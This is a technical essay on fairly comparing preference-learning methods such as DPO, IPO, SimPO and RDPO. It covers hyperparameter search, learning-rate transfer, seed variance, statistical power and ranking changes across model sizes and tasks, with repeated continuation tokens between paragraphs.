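Both studies concern pretraining, which starts from random weights and aims for a lower loss, whereas preference learning starts from a trained model and aims for a reward. The argument against identical settings still applies, because it only requires that candidates have different best settings. The tiny learning rate is much less promising as a way to compare methods.

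If the learning rate is so small that the policy hardly moves, DPO and IPO do almost the same thing, and the experiment can't show which is better. Let Δ be the log ratio of policy to reference probability for the preferred output, minus the same log ratio for the rejected output. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so Δ is zero for every pair, and the gradient of DPO's loss is −(β/2)∇Δ. IPO's loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², and its gradient at the same point is −(1/β)∇Δ. The two gradients point in the same direction for every value of β. A tiny learning rate might still help to compare sets of preference data under one method, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues tested.

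Preference learning also lacks a reliable loss. Mahadik and colleagues tested picking the DPO settings with the lowest validation loss. On a scale from 0 for the best settings to 1 for the worst, these settings scored 0.62 on average for chat quality, and at 0.6 billion parameters they were the worst of all. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different β aren't directly comparable. But the loss was an inconsistent guide even at a fixed β. The experimenter has to evaluate the trained policies' outputs instead, so each trial requires more resources.

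Lourie and colleagues also found that large models are easy to tune, but this may not hold for DPO. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst settings, which means the best model would beat the worst in about 84.5 per cent of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it began. The ranking of settings could differ greatly between neighbouring model sizes, and settings tuned on one preference dataset didn't reliably work on another.

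The best settings also depended on the measure. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best chat quality, while a rate five times as high gave the best average on seven fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and exact instruction-following. A comparison of methods tuned for one goal may therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

### Methods that changed places as models grew

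Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the best settings and the leading methods both changed with model size. Their methods use the preference label and a rating gap, which is a measure of how much better the preferred output is. RDPO's β₁ setting controls how much weight the method gives these ratings, with smaller values giving them more weight. RIPO is a version of RDPO based on IPO, and RPO is an earlier method that also uses ratings.

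The team tested the methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion. It re-tuned the competing methods for SmolLM2 because the best settings at 7 to 8 billion could be very different from the best ones at smaller sizes. RDPO's best β₁ also changed, from 0.1 on Zephyr-7B to 0.005 on SmolLM2-1.7B, and the lower value puts twenty times as much weight on the ratings.

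At 135 million parameters, RPO and RIPO led, with RDPO third. At 360 million the three were about equal, and at 1.7 billion RDPO was clearly ahead. RDPO also had the highest average win rate at 7 to 8 billion. An experimenter who tested only the smallest model would probably have chosen the wrong method to scale up. Re-tuning makes it less likely that bad settings caused the change in ranking, although random variation between training runs may have contributed. Li also found that the ranking of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

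Tuning was less even across methods in the tests at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ for RDPO on Zephyr-7B and five values of the corresponding setting for ML-RDPO, another of their own methods. Most competitors used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, though the team lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ for IPO and one other method. RDPO's five values produced AlpacaEval win rates from 11.7 to 23.4 per cent, with an average of 16.8, while the model scored 15.1 before preference training. The best value therefore scored 6.6 points above the average, and the worst scored below the model with no preference training. DPO's usual settings come from other people's tuning, so they are better than a random guess, but some of RDPO's lead may still come from the extra search.

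### Rules that carry a learning rate upwards

A formula that predicted the large model's best learning rate from the small one's would save much of this work. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, provides one for pretraining. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that, in the standard set-up, widening a network changes the size of each update relative to the weights, so the best learning rate changes too. μP keeps that relative size steady by rescaling the initial weights and the learning rates of the hidden layers. For a network 16 times wider, for example, the experimenter can keep the base rate found on the small model and divide it by 16 for the hidden layers.

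*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that in the original μP experiments, settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model worked for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the search used 7 per cent of the compute of one pretraining run. μP doesn't guarantee that batch size or training length will transfer, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which its benefit appeared mainly early in training unless the experimenters also adjusted weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Keeping the best learning rate steadier across model sizes also doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), μP reduced the variation in the best rate across four model sizes from about fivefold to twofold, but the default set-up had a lower loss at every size.

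Nobody appears to have published a test of μP for preference training. One reason to expect difficulties is that μP prescribes how to initialise the network, but preference learning starts from a network that is already trained, often by another organisation. Another is that μP has no rule for β or for the quality of the reference model.

LoRA avoids the initialisation problem because it trains a new adapter. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derived learning-rate rules for LoRA similar to μP's. With one common initialisation and a constant multiplier on the adapter, quadrupling the rank, which sets the adapter's size, should halve the best learning rate. With another initialisation, the best rate doesn't depend on the rank and matches the best rate for training all the weights. An experimenter could then search for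 the full-finetuning rate using LoRA runs on the target model itself, which take less compute. Chen and colleagues report that the rules held in language, vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, but that doesn't establish they hold for DPO.

Their rule also suggests a problem with using one learning rate for every model size. Haque and colleagues used rank 8 adapters for their smallest model and rank 32 adapters for their two largest, with a constant multiplier. If the adapters had the common initialisation, the two largest models should have had at most half the smallest model's learning rate, but Haque and colleagues used the same rate for all their models.

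### A tuning procedure

Without a tested formula, the experimenter has to search. The following steps keep the search from deciding the winner.

1. **Choose ranges for each method separately.** The same symbol can mean different things in different methods. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched β from 0.005 to 1 for DPO but from 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, which also has a second setting of its own. Equal numerical ranges would have been useless for one of them.

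2. **Give every method the same number of runs.** *Pre-DPO* first tried 7 settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, then combined the two best of each with four learning rates, for a total of 15 and 20 runs. SimPO's extra setting explains the difference, but five more runs for DPO would have removed any doubt. Equal computing time is a different standard. In the length experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, it would have allowed twelve runs of DPO for each run of PPO, so a paper should say which standard it used.

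3. **Vary the learning rate and β together.** *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that β scales the size of DPO's gradient, so changing it also changes how fast the model learns. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned the learning rate at β = 0.2, then tuned β at the winning rate and found that 0.2 was best. That order of search favours 0.2. A grid of four learning rates and four values of β takes 16 runs and avoids the problem.

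4. **Stop weak runs early, by the same rule for every method.** Mahadik and colleagues could get useful information about the final ranking after about 20 to 30 per cent of training. A method that starts slowly could lose out under this rule, so a few slow starters should run to the end as a check.

5. **Select settings by the measure that the final claim uses.** If the claim is about chat quality, the experimenter should tune for chat quality, and should keep the prompts for tuning separate from those for the final test. The choice of checkpoint is also part of tuning and should follow the same rule.

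6. **Extend the range if the best value is at its edge.** In the paraphrase-detection experiments of *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction*, the smallest learning rate tried did slightly better than the rest, so a still smaller one might have won. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested at least six values of β, with four learning rates for most methods. In its Llama runs, DPO and IPO kept getting worse as the rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The experimenters sensibly skipped the lowest rate, but 10⁻⁶ was the top of their range, and the same trend was a reason to try a higher one. Mahadik and colleagues did extend their ranges, and the best rate for chat quality at 4 billion parameters was below the lowest rate in the grid that all sizes shared. If one method gets extra runs for this reason, the others should get as many.

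7. **Report the search as well as the winner.** Readers need the ranges, the number of runs per method, the chosen values and preferably the score of every run. They can then see whether a method wins over a broad range or only at one lucky point.

8. **Search again at the next size.** The small model's best values can mark the centre of a narrower grid, but the grid should still extend at least one step in each direction. If the best value moves to an edge there, the small model's settings haven't transferred, and every method in the comparison needs a wider search.

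## Telling a real difference from noise

Even if all the methods are equally good and each has had a fair search for good settings, one will score highest. Before scaling up the winner, the experimenter needs to know how much the scores would vary across repeats of the whole experiment.

### Where the variation comes from

A new training seed changes the order of the data, the starting values of any new weights, such as a LoRA adapter, and, in PPO, the outputs that the policy learns from. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so any spread in scores had to come from training. That spread was about twice the usual error bar, which ignores differences between training runs.

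The finished model adds more variation if it samples its answers. The choice of test prompts also adds variation, because the test includes only a few of the prompts the experimenter cares about. A judge's random mistakes add variation too.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same questions, from data noise, which comes from a new set of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Repeated runs on one test set can't reveal data noise. Suppose two models each give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and they get 50 and 52 right on 100 true-or-false questions. Repeating the test gives the same scores every time, but each model's score has a standard deviation of about 5 across new sets of 100 questions, so a new set could easily reverse the order.

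*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a model's score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n questions that the model answers correctly. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, has 1,319 questions, so a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

Comparisons become much more precise when both methods answer the same prompts and the experimenter analyses the difference on each prompt:

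Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose each method's true reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and the two methods' rewards have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the difference between them is 0.08 per prompt if the methods are tested on separate prompts and 0.016 if they are tested on the same ones. Using the same prompts therefore reduces the noise as much as collecting five times as many separate prompts.

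Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. If the experimenter also averages many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, so two single runs near 50 per cent on GSM8K would have to differ by about 2.7 points. Wang measured this only on tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for rewards or preference judgements.

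Several completions of one prompt are not independent observations. An experimenter with four completions for each of 250 prompts should average the four scores for each prompt, then calculate the standard error over the 250 averages. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring the grouping made the standard error a third of its correct size. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired and grouped results.

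Comparisons can also be paired by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculates the gain from DPO within each of five seeds, then averages the gains. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three seeds. The average is 3.1, but with only three seeds the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.4 to 4.7. The paper lists the seed used during development separately, which is sensible because a method's designers may have made choices that happen to suit that seed.

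### Twenty variants and a hundred runs

These calculations can change how we interpret a result, as Li's sweep of 20 DPO versions with five seeds each shows. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model and used the published default settings for its DPO version. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Li tested every trained model on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with greedy decoding.

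Li ran a Welch's t-test comparing each of the 19 other versions with plain DPO. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and 19 independent tests of equal methods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5 per cent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

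| Variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Lead over DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and estimates that changing the loss function has an effect of about 1 point.

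### What five seeds can detect

A test that finds no winner is informative only if it would probably have found one. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Li claims 80 per cent power for differences of 1 point or more, but the standard deviation in the table doesn't support this. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, then

standard error of the difference = 2.27 × √(2/5) = 1.44 points

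detectable difference = (3.01 + 0.84) × 1.44 = 5.5 points

The 3.01 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a p-value of 0.0026, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time. Without the correction, 1.96 replaces 3.01 and the detectable difference is 4.0 points. Even these figures are too low, because they use a normal approximation that treats the standard deviation as known, and five seeds give only a rough estimate of it. A t-test with the correction would need a difference of 7 to 8 points.

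The power to detect a real gain of 1 point is about 1 per cent with the correction and 11 per cent without it. Li equates 1 point with a Cohen's d of 0.8, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, but with DPO's standard deviation that gap would be 1.8 points. The uncorrected test would detect a 1.8-point gain only about a quarter of the time. Achieving the claimed power would take about 153 seeds per variant, or some 3,000 runs. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours of training, so 3,000 would take roughly 900 GPU-hours.

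ORPO's lead of 4.12 points over DPO in the sweep has a 95 per cent interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 on its own, and about −2 to +10 after correction for 19 comparisons, so ORPO could be slightly worse than DPO or much better. A gain of more than about 10 points is unlikely for any of the variants at their default settings on this task. SimPO's deficit is too large to be due to chance. The intervals are too wide to show that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point.

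To claim that two methods are practically equal, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 1 point, and then shows that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 1 point of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance. ORPO's interval is far too wide to pass such a test.

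### How far luck carries the best of twenty

Suppose all 20 versions were equally good and each varied between seeds as much as DPO. The average of five seeds would have a standard error of 2.27/√5, or about 1.02 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version would score about 1.9 points above the average by luck. With one seed each, it would score about 4.2 points above the average, slightly more than ORPO's actual lead.

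ORPO's lead over five seeds is more than twice what luck would typically produce, so it's worth a second test. Training ORPO and DPO on ten new seeds each would take about 6 GPU-hours. If the standard deviations stayed the same, this test would have 80 per cent power to detect a gain of a little over 2 points, and it would need no correction for multiple comparisons because it makes only one. The new test should exclude the results from the original five seeds, because ORPO was chosen for its high scores on them.

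A team can plan from the start to screen many variants with a few seeds and then test the best one or two with new seeds. The first stage only selects candidates, so it can use a lenient threshold.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Because of the seed bug in Li's main comparison, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18 per cent with each of three seeds. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which ordered the data, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another number. Training also started from fixed pretrained weights, so the three supposedly independent runs were identical.

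The apparent standard deviation of zero made a lucky score look certain. After Li fixed the bug, DPO scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22, an average 2.1 points below the original result. Four checks can catch this kind of error early:

- Compare the final losses of different seeds to the last digit. If they match exactly, the seeds probably had no effect.
- Record which examples are in the first few batches. They should differ between seeds, but methods that share a seed should get the same order, so that their results can be paired.
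- Compare checksums of the trained weights. Different seeds should give different checksums.
- Run one seed twice. Any difference between the two runs comes from something other than the seed, such as the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

Comparing DPO with itself, using two separate groups of seeds, tests the whole procedure. At the 0.05 threshold, this should produce a significant difference only about once in 20 tries. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model.

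The bug also casts doubt on the 20-variant sweep. Twelve of the variants had identical final losses for all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points. Identical weights and greedy decoding should give almost identical answers, and Li doesn't explain where the variation came from. If it came from the evaluation, the five results per variant are not five independent training runs, and the p-values don't measure what they appear to. The power calculation uses the reported standard deviations, so it has the same weakness.

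The repaired runs don't settle how much DPO varies. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 points for the three new DPO runs. The usual formula, which divides by one less than the number of runs, gives 0.75. With only three runs, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.4 to 4.7 points, which includes the sweep's 2.27. If the true standard deviation were 0.75, five seeds would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.8 points after correction, which is still well above 1 point.

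These runs also give some evidence that one variant, IPO, beats DPO. It scored higher on all three seeds, by 2.96, 2.73 and 3.79 points, an average lead of 3.2 points with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. The comparison was chosen after the fact, and the interval covers variation between seeds but not between sets of questions. Still, IPO had a similar lead of 2.6 points in the sweep, so a real advantage of around 3 points on this task seems more likely than none.

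### Thousands of runs and 200 prompts

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, which took over 30,000 hours on TPUs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, using a learned reward model for each. They also trained it on the Reddit summaries with a reward formula that combined ROUGE and a length penalty.

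For each algorithm they tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm, or 27 combinations. They used reward and ROUGE to pick the best runs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the answers from each winner with the starting model's answers on 200 prompts. They name five consistently strong methods:

- IPO
- DPO, in a version that collects new preferences during training, unlike Li's
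- REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method
- GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt
- best-of-n cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples

The final comparison is imprecise despite the large number of runs. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the test has 80 per cent power only when the expected win rate is about 60 per cent or more. The judge was also right only about 70 per cent of the time. If its mistakes don't favour either side, a method must actually be better on 75 per cent of prompts for the judge to prefer it on an expected 60 per cent.

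On summaries, GRPO won 75 per cent of comparisons, while DPO, IPO and REINFORCE with a baseline each won 69 per cent. That six-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors in an unpaired calculation, so it is unclear which of these methods is best. The test does distinguish them from the weakest method, deep Q-networks, which won 35 per cent. IPO won only 51 per cent on the dialogues, which casts doubt on its reputation for consistency.

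GRPO's 75 per cent win rate is suspiciously high. A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time regardless of the method can't give any method an expected win rate above 70 per cent. GRPO's score is about 1.5 standard errors above that limit, so the excess may be luck. These answers may also have been easier to judge than the ones used to measure the judge's accuracy, or the judge may be biased towards something in GRPO's style.

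Spangher and colleagues report no repeated seeds for the winning settings, and a large search can't replace them. If all 27 combinations were equally good, the best of 27 single runs would still score about 2 standard deviations above the average, which favours unstable methods. In Li's sweep, the standard deviation was 0.60 points for ORPO and 5.13 for AlphaPO, another variant, so a search of this size would inflate ORPO's score by about 1.2 points and AlphaPO's by about 10. Retraining each winner with new seeds and testing it on new prompts removes this advantage.

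### Choosing a test set that separates methods

More seeds and prompts help little if the methods hardly differ on the test. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose choosing test sets by their ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints. They divide each by the average score so tests with different units can be compared.

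They tried the ratio on the 25 pretraining collections that Magnusson and colleagues had used. Across tests, it correlated at 0.79 with how often results from small models identified the better collection for a 1-billion-parameter model. Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. Variation between checkpoints is a convenient measure of noise because it requires no extra training, and tests that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between seeds. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate, and 20 usually gave one within 20 per cent.

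GSM8K did badly by this measure in small pretrained models, with a ratio of 1.2. Its scores for 150-million-parameter models identified the better collection in only 46 per cent of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring the probability of the correct answer's text instead of counting correct answers raised the ratio to 7.0 and the success rate to 77 per cent. Removing noisy parts of a test also helped. Sixteen subjects selected from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave more reliable decisions than the whole test.

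Averaging results over checkpoints also reduces noise and takes little compute. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs on software-engineering problems differed by 1.7 standard errors when each model answered each question once. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

To choose a test for preference learning, an experimenter can train a few familiar methods with several seeds, divide the gap between the best and worst methods on each test by the standard deviation between seeds, and prefer the test with the highest ratio. The methods should be about as good as the ones under study, because one very bad method can make a test look better than it is. In Li's sweep, the gap on GSM8K was 15.7 points, or 6.9 times DPO's standard deviation between seeds. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two weakest variants, the ratio falls to 3.6.

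The evidence from Heineman and colleagues comes only from pretrained models, and their change of scoring doesn't carry over well to preference learning. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred outputs in its data even while the policy improves, as Tajwar and colleagues saw on AlpacaFarm. On a task with a known true reward, it is better to use the average reward over several completions of each prompt, which also reflects small improvements and measures the text the policy writes.

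## Checking a result on other model sizes, model families and tasks

A method can win a comparison that has enough seeds, enough prompts and fair tuning, and still lose on a larger model, another task or a model from another family. To check for this, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison with a different model size, task and model family, preferably changing one at a time.

### SimPO's rise from last to first

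Li's comparison of eight algorithms shows how much results can change with model size. As in the 20-variant sweep, every run trained a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on GSM8K problems. Five of the algorithms are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of examples. These are supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, DPO, IPO, SimPO, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The other three are versions of GRPO and sample new answers during training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training with each offline method.

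| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters, more than 10 points behind the next-worst, but the best at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last, so a team that picked the top offline method at 1.5 billion would have ended up with the worst one at 7 billion. Nine of the ten pairs of offline methods switched order between the two sizes, giving a Spearman correlation of −0.9. One version of GRPO scored highest of all the methods at 1.5 billion, with 58.0 per cent, but Li didn't run it on the larger models because each run needs two GPUs.

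Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict behaviour at 7 billion, and advises people to test at the size they intend to use. That advice is sound whatever caused the reversal, but the cause matters to anyone who can't test at the larger size. They can correct for a scoring rule or a bad setting in a small experiment, but not for a real effect of size.

### Did size cause the reversal?

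Scoring explains part of the change in ranking between model sizes. Li's main results use strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. Flexible matching takes the last number in the output instead. Under flexible matching, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 85.0 per cent, followed by IPO (83.1), KTO (82.5), SimPO (81.0) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3). At 1.5 billion, the order is the same under both rules. With flexible matching, SimPO is the worst of the four preference methods at both sizes, and its gap to DPO narrows only from about 7 points at 1.5 billion to 4 at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning still falls from first at the smaller size to last at the larger.

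Li attributes the differences between the methods at 7 billion parameters to formatting and says SimPO learned the format best. But a perfectly formatted answer should score the same under both rules, and SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under strict matching than under the other rule. This suggests that the model often marked the right answer and then wrote another number after it, perhaps because it kept writing past the end of the problem. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether this happened.

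The 3-billion-parameter results are even harder to interpret. The starting model scored 10.7 per cent under strict matching and 62.9 per cent under flexible matching, so it could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answers in the required format. In Li's original runs, supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0 per cent but lowered the flexible score to 44.3 per cent. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9 and 40.6 per cent. Whether the training appears to have helped modestly or done serious damage depends on the matching rule, so these results do little to show what happened between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

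Another difference is that Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter model. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. Supervised fine-tuning scored 18.35 per cent with full training and 18.04 with LoRA, DPO scored 14.44 and 16.00, and SimPO scored 6.90 both times. Li infers that LoRA makes no detectable difference and that size caused the reversal.

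This test is sensible but supports the conclusion only weakly. It omits one of the four combinations, full training at 7 billion parameters, and LoRA may matter more on a larger model. The 3-billion-parameter scores also depend mostly on formatting and come from one or two seeds. Oddly, the LoRA scores for supervised fine-tuning and SimPO match those of the original full-training runs to the second decimal. I would want evidence that the LoRA setting took effect before relying on the comparison.

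Li also attributes DPO's 67.9-point gain between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter LoRA runs to model size. The starting models already differed by 65.1 points, so most of that gain existed before preference training. Improvement over the starting model is the useful figure for comparing methods, and it rose from 5.3 to 8.0 points for DPO and from −3.8 to 10.0 for SimPO.

SimPO's settings are a more serious problem. The method compares the average log probability per token of the two outputs:

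loss = −log σ(β × gap − γ)

The gap is the preferred output's average minus the rejected output's, and γ is a margin that the scaled gap should exceed. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced the method in *SimPO*, recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Li describes the settings in the 20-variant sweep as published defaults, but the β used for SimPO is at least twenty times lower than Meng, Xia and Chen recommend.

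The target gap in training is γ divided by β. In Li's runs it is 5 nats per token, so the tokens of the preferred output should be about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one. In the four set-ups that Meng and colleagues report, the target is between 0.12 and 0.8 nats, or a factor of 1.1 to 2.2. Two fluent answers from the same model are unlikely to differ by a factor of 150 per token, so the loss in Li's runs barely reduces the weight of pairs that the model already distinguishes. A pair with a gap of 1 nat keeps 96 per cent of the weight it would have with no gap, compared with 31 per cent under the settings Meng and colleagues chose for their Llama 3 Instruct model.

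Other work suggests that a β of 0.1 is a poor choice for SimPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 or 1.5. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched from 0.3 to 3.0 for SimPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO is very sensitive to β because β controls both how far the method discounts well-separated pairs and how large its gradients are.

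Li used the same β at every size, so β alone can't explain the reversal. But a bad setting may harm a small model more than a large one, in which case SimPO's rise would partly be a recovery from poor tuning. Li's results don't show whether this happened, because nobody searched for SimPO's best settings at either size. They also don't show whether SimPO would still have been the only significantly worse variant in the sweep with its authors' settings.

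Noise is a smaller concern for the main result. Under strict matching, SimPO went from 10.4 points behind DPO to 2.0 points ahead at 7 billion parameters, a change too large to be explained by the seed variation seen at the smaller sizes. The 2.0-point lead itself is too small to show that SimPO beats DPO at 7 billion. It amounts to 26 of the 1,319 questions, and two seeds of DPO at 3 billion differed by 4.0 points. Li fixed the seed bug at 1.5 and 3 billion but did not repeat the 7-billion runs, so each score there is effectively from one training run.

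The data may also have changed with the model. Supervised fine-tuning used GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference methods used answers generated by a model. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less to gain from GSM8K's solutions, and its own answers are probably better to learn from. That could explain the fall of supervised fine-tuning without any difference between the algorithms.

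These results all come from one author and one model family, and Li acknowledges the second limitation. The SmolLM2 experiments, in which RDPO overtook its rivals after re-tuning, are better evidence that size itself can change a ranking. Li's study is more useful for showing that a reversal can have several causes at once, and that the experimenter must first rule out those that are easiest to test.

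### A score on another test and training on another task

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder, competition-level problems. On GSM8K, 19.3 points separate the best of five methods from the worst. On MATH the spread is 0.54 points, and the order is different:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of GRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.36 | 27.04 |
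| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 |

Li describes this as an inversion of the rankings, with SimPO rising from last to second. But SimPO beats DPO on MATH by only 11 problems out of 5,000, and the gap between first and last is only 27. A score of about 27 per cent on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.63 points. If five equally good models answered the same problems, and the differences between them were as noisy as for typical pairs of models, we would expect the best to beat the worst by about 1 point through luck alone. The observed gap is about half that. The order on MATH is therefore almost no evidence of which method is better, and it could easily be different on another test.

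The small spread on MATH still rules out a difference anywhere near 19 points. The advantage some methods gained on GSM8K did not carry over to harder mathematics. On three tests of science questions and common sense, the trained models averaged between 59.0 and 59.5 per cent, compared with 59.3 for the starting model, so the training had hardly any effect there. The results were similar at 7 billion parameters, with a spread of 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on the general tests.

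Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task a model trains on. That may be right, but every model learned from GSM8K problems and none learned from MATH problems, so the scores show only how far the effects of GSM8K training carry over to other tasks. Finding out whether DPO or SimPO is better for competition mathematics would require collecting preference pairs on competition problems and training new models on them with each method. Papers often present results on extra benchmarks as evidence that a method works on many tasks, but those results show only that one trained model did well on many tests.

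Extra tests are also useful for finding out what the training damaged. Meng and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model of 7 billion parameters on general chat data with nine methods. SimPO came first on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with a length-controlled win rate of 32.1 per cent against 26.8 for DPO. On GSM8K the same SimPO model came last of the nine with 35.3 per cent, about 5 points below the model it started from. Li's advice to prefer SimPO at 7 billion parameters for its GSM8K accuracy therefore fails on the same test for a model of the same size from a different family, trained on different data.

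Even two tests of the same ability can rank methods differently. Meng and colleagues also scored these Mistral models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten. All nine methods scored between 7.5 and 7.8, and IPO, which had the lowest win rate of the nine on AlpacaEval 2, tied for the top score. MT-Bench can't rank these methods with 80 questions and a spread of 0.3 points, and an experimenter who used only MT-Bench might have kept IPO and dropped SimPO.

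Meng and colleagues stress that poor tuning of competing methods may have distorted earlier comparisons, and they searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. But they tried twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO. Some of SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 could come from this extra tuning, although it led in both Mistral set-ups.

### PPO, DPO and a loss found by search

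The choice of task can affect which method researchers believe is better, as the debate over PPO and DPO shows. DPO matched or beat PPO in its first tests, which used film reviews, Reddit summaries and short dialogues. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two on dialogue and programming problems, and PPO did better throughout. PPO's results were most striking on competitive programming, where a program must pass every test and most attempts fail. This fits the earlier finding by Tajwar and colleagues that fresh outputs help most when good outputs are rare.

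Xu and colleagues changed the task and also improved PPO, with larger batches, normalised advantages (how much better than expected an output scored) and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Some of the early preference for DPO may therefore reflect badly tuned PPO. When a paper reports that a ranking changed on a new task, experimenters should check whether the implementations changed too.

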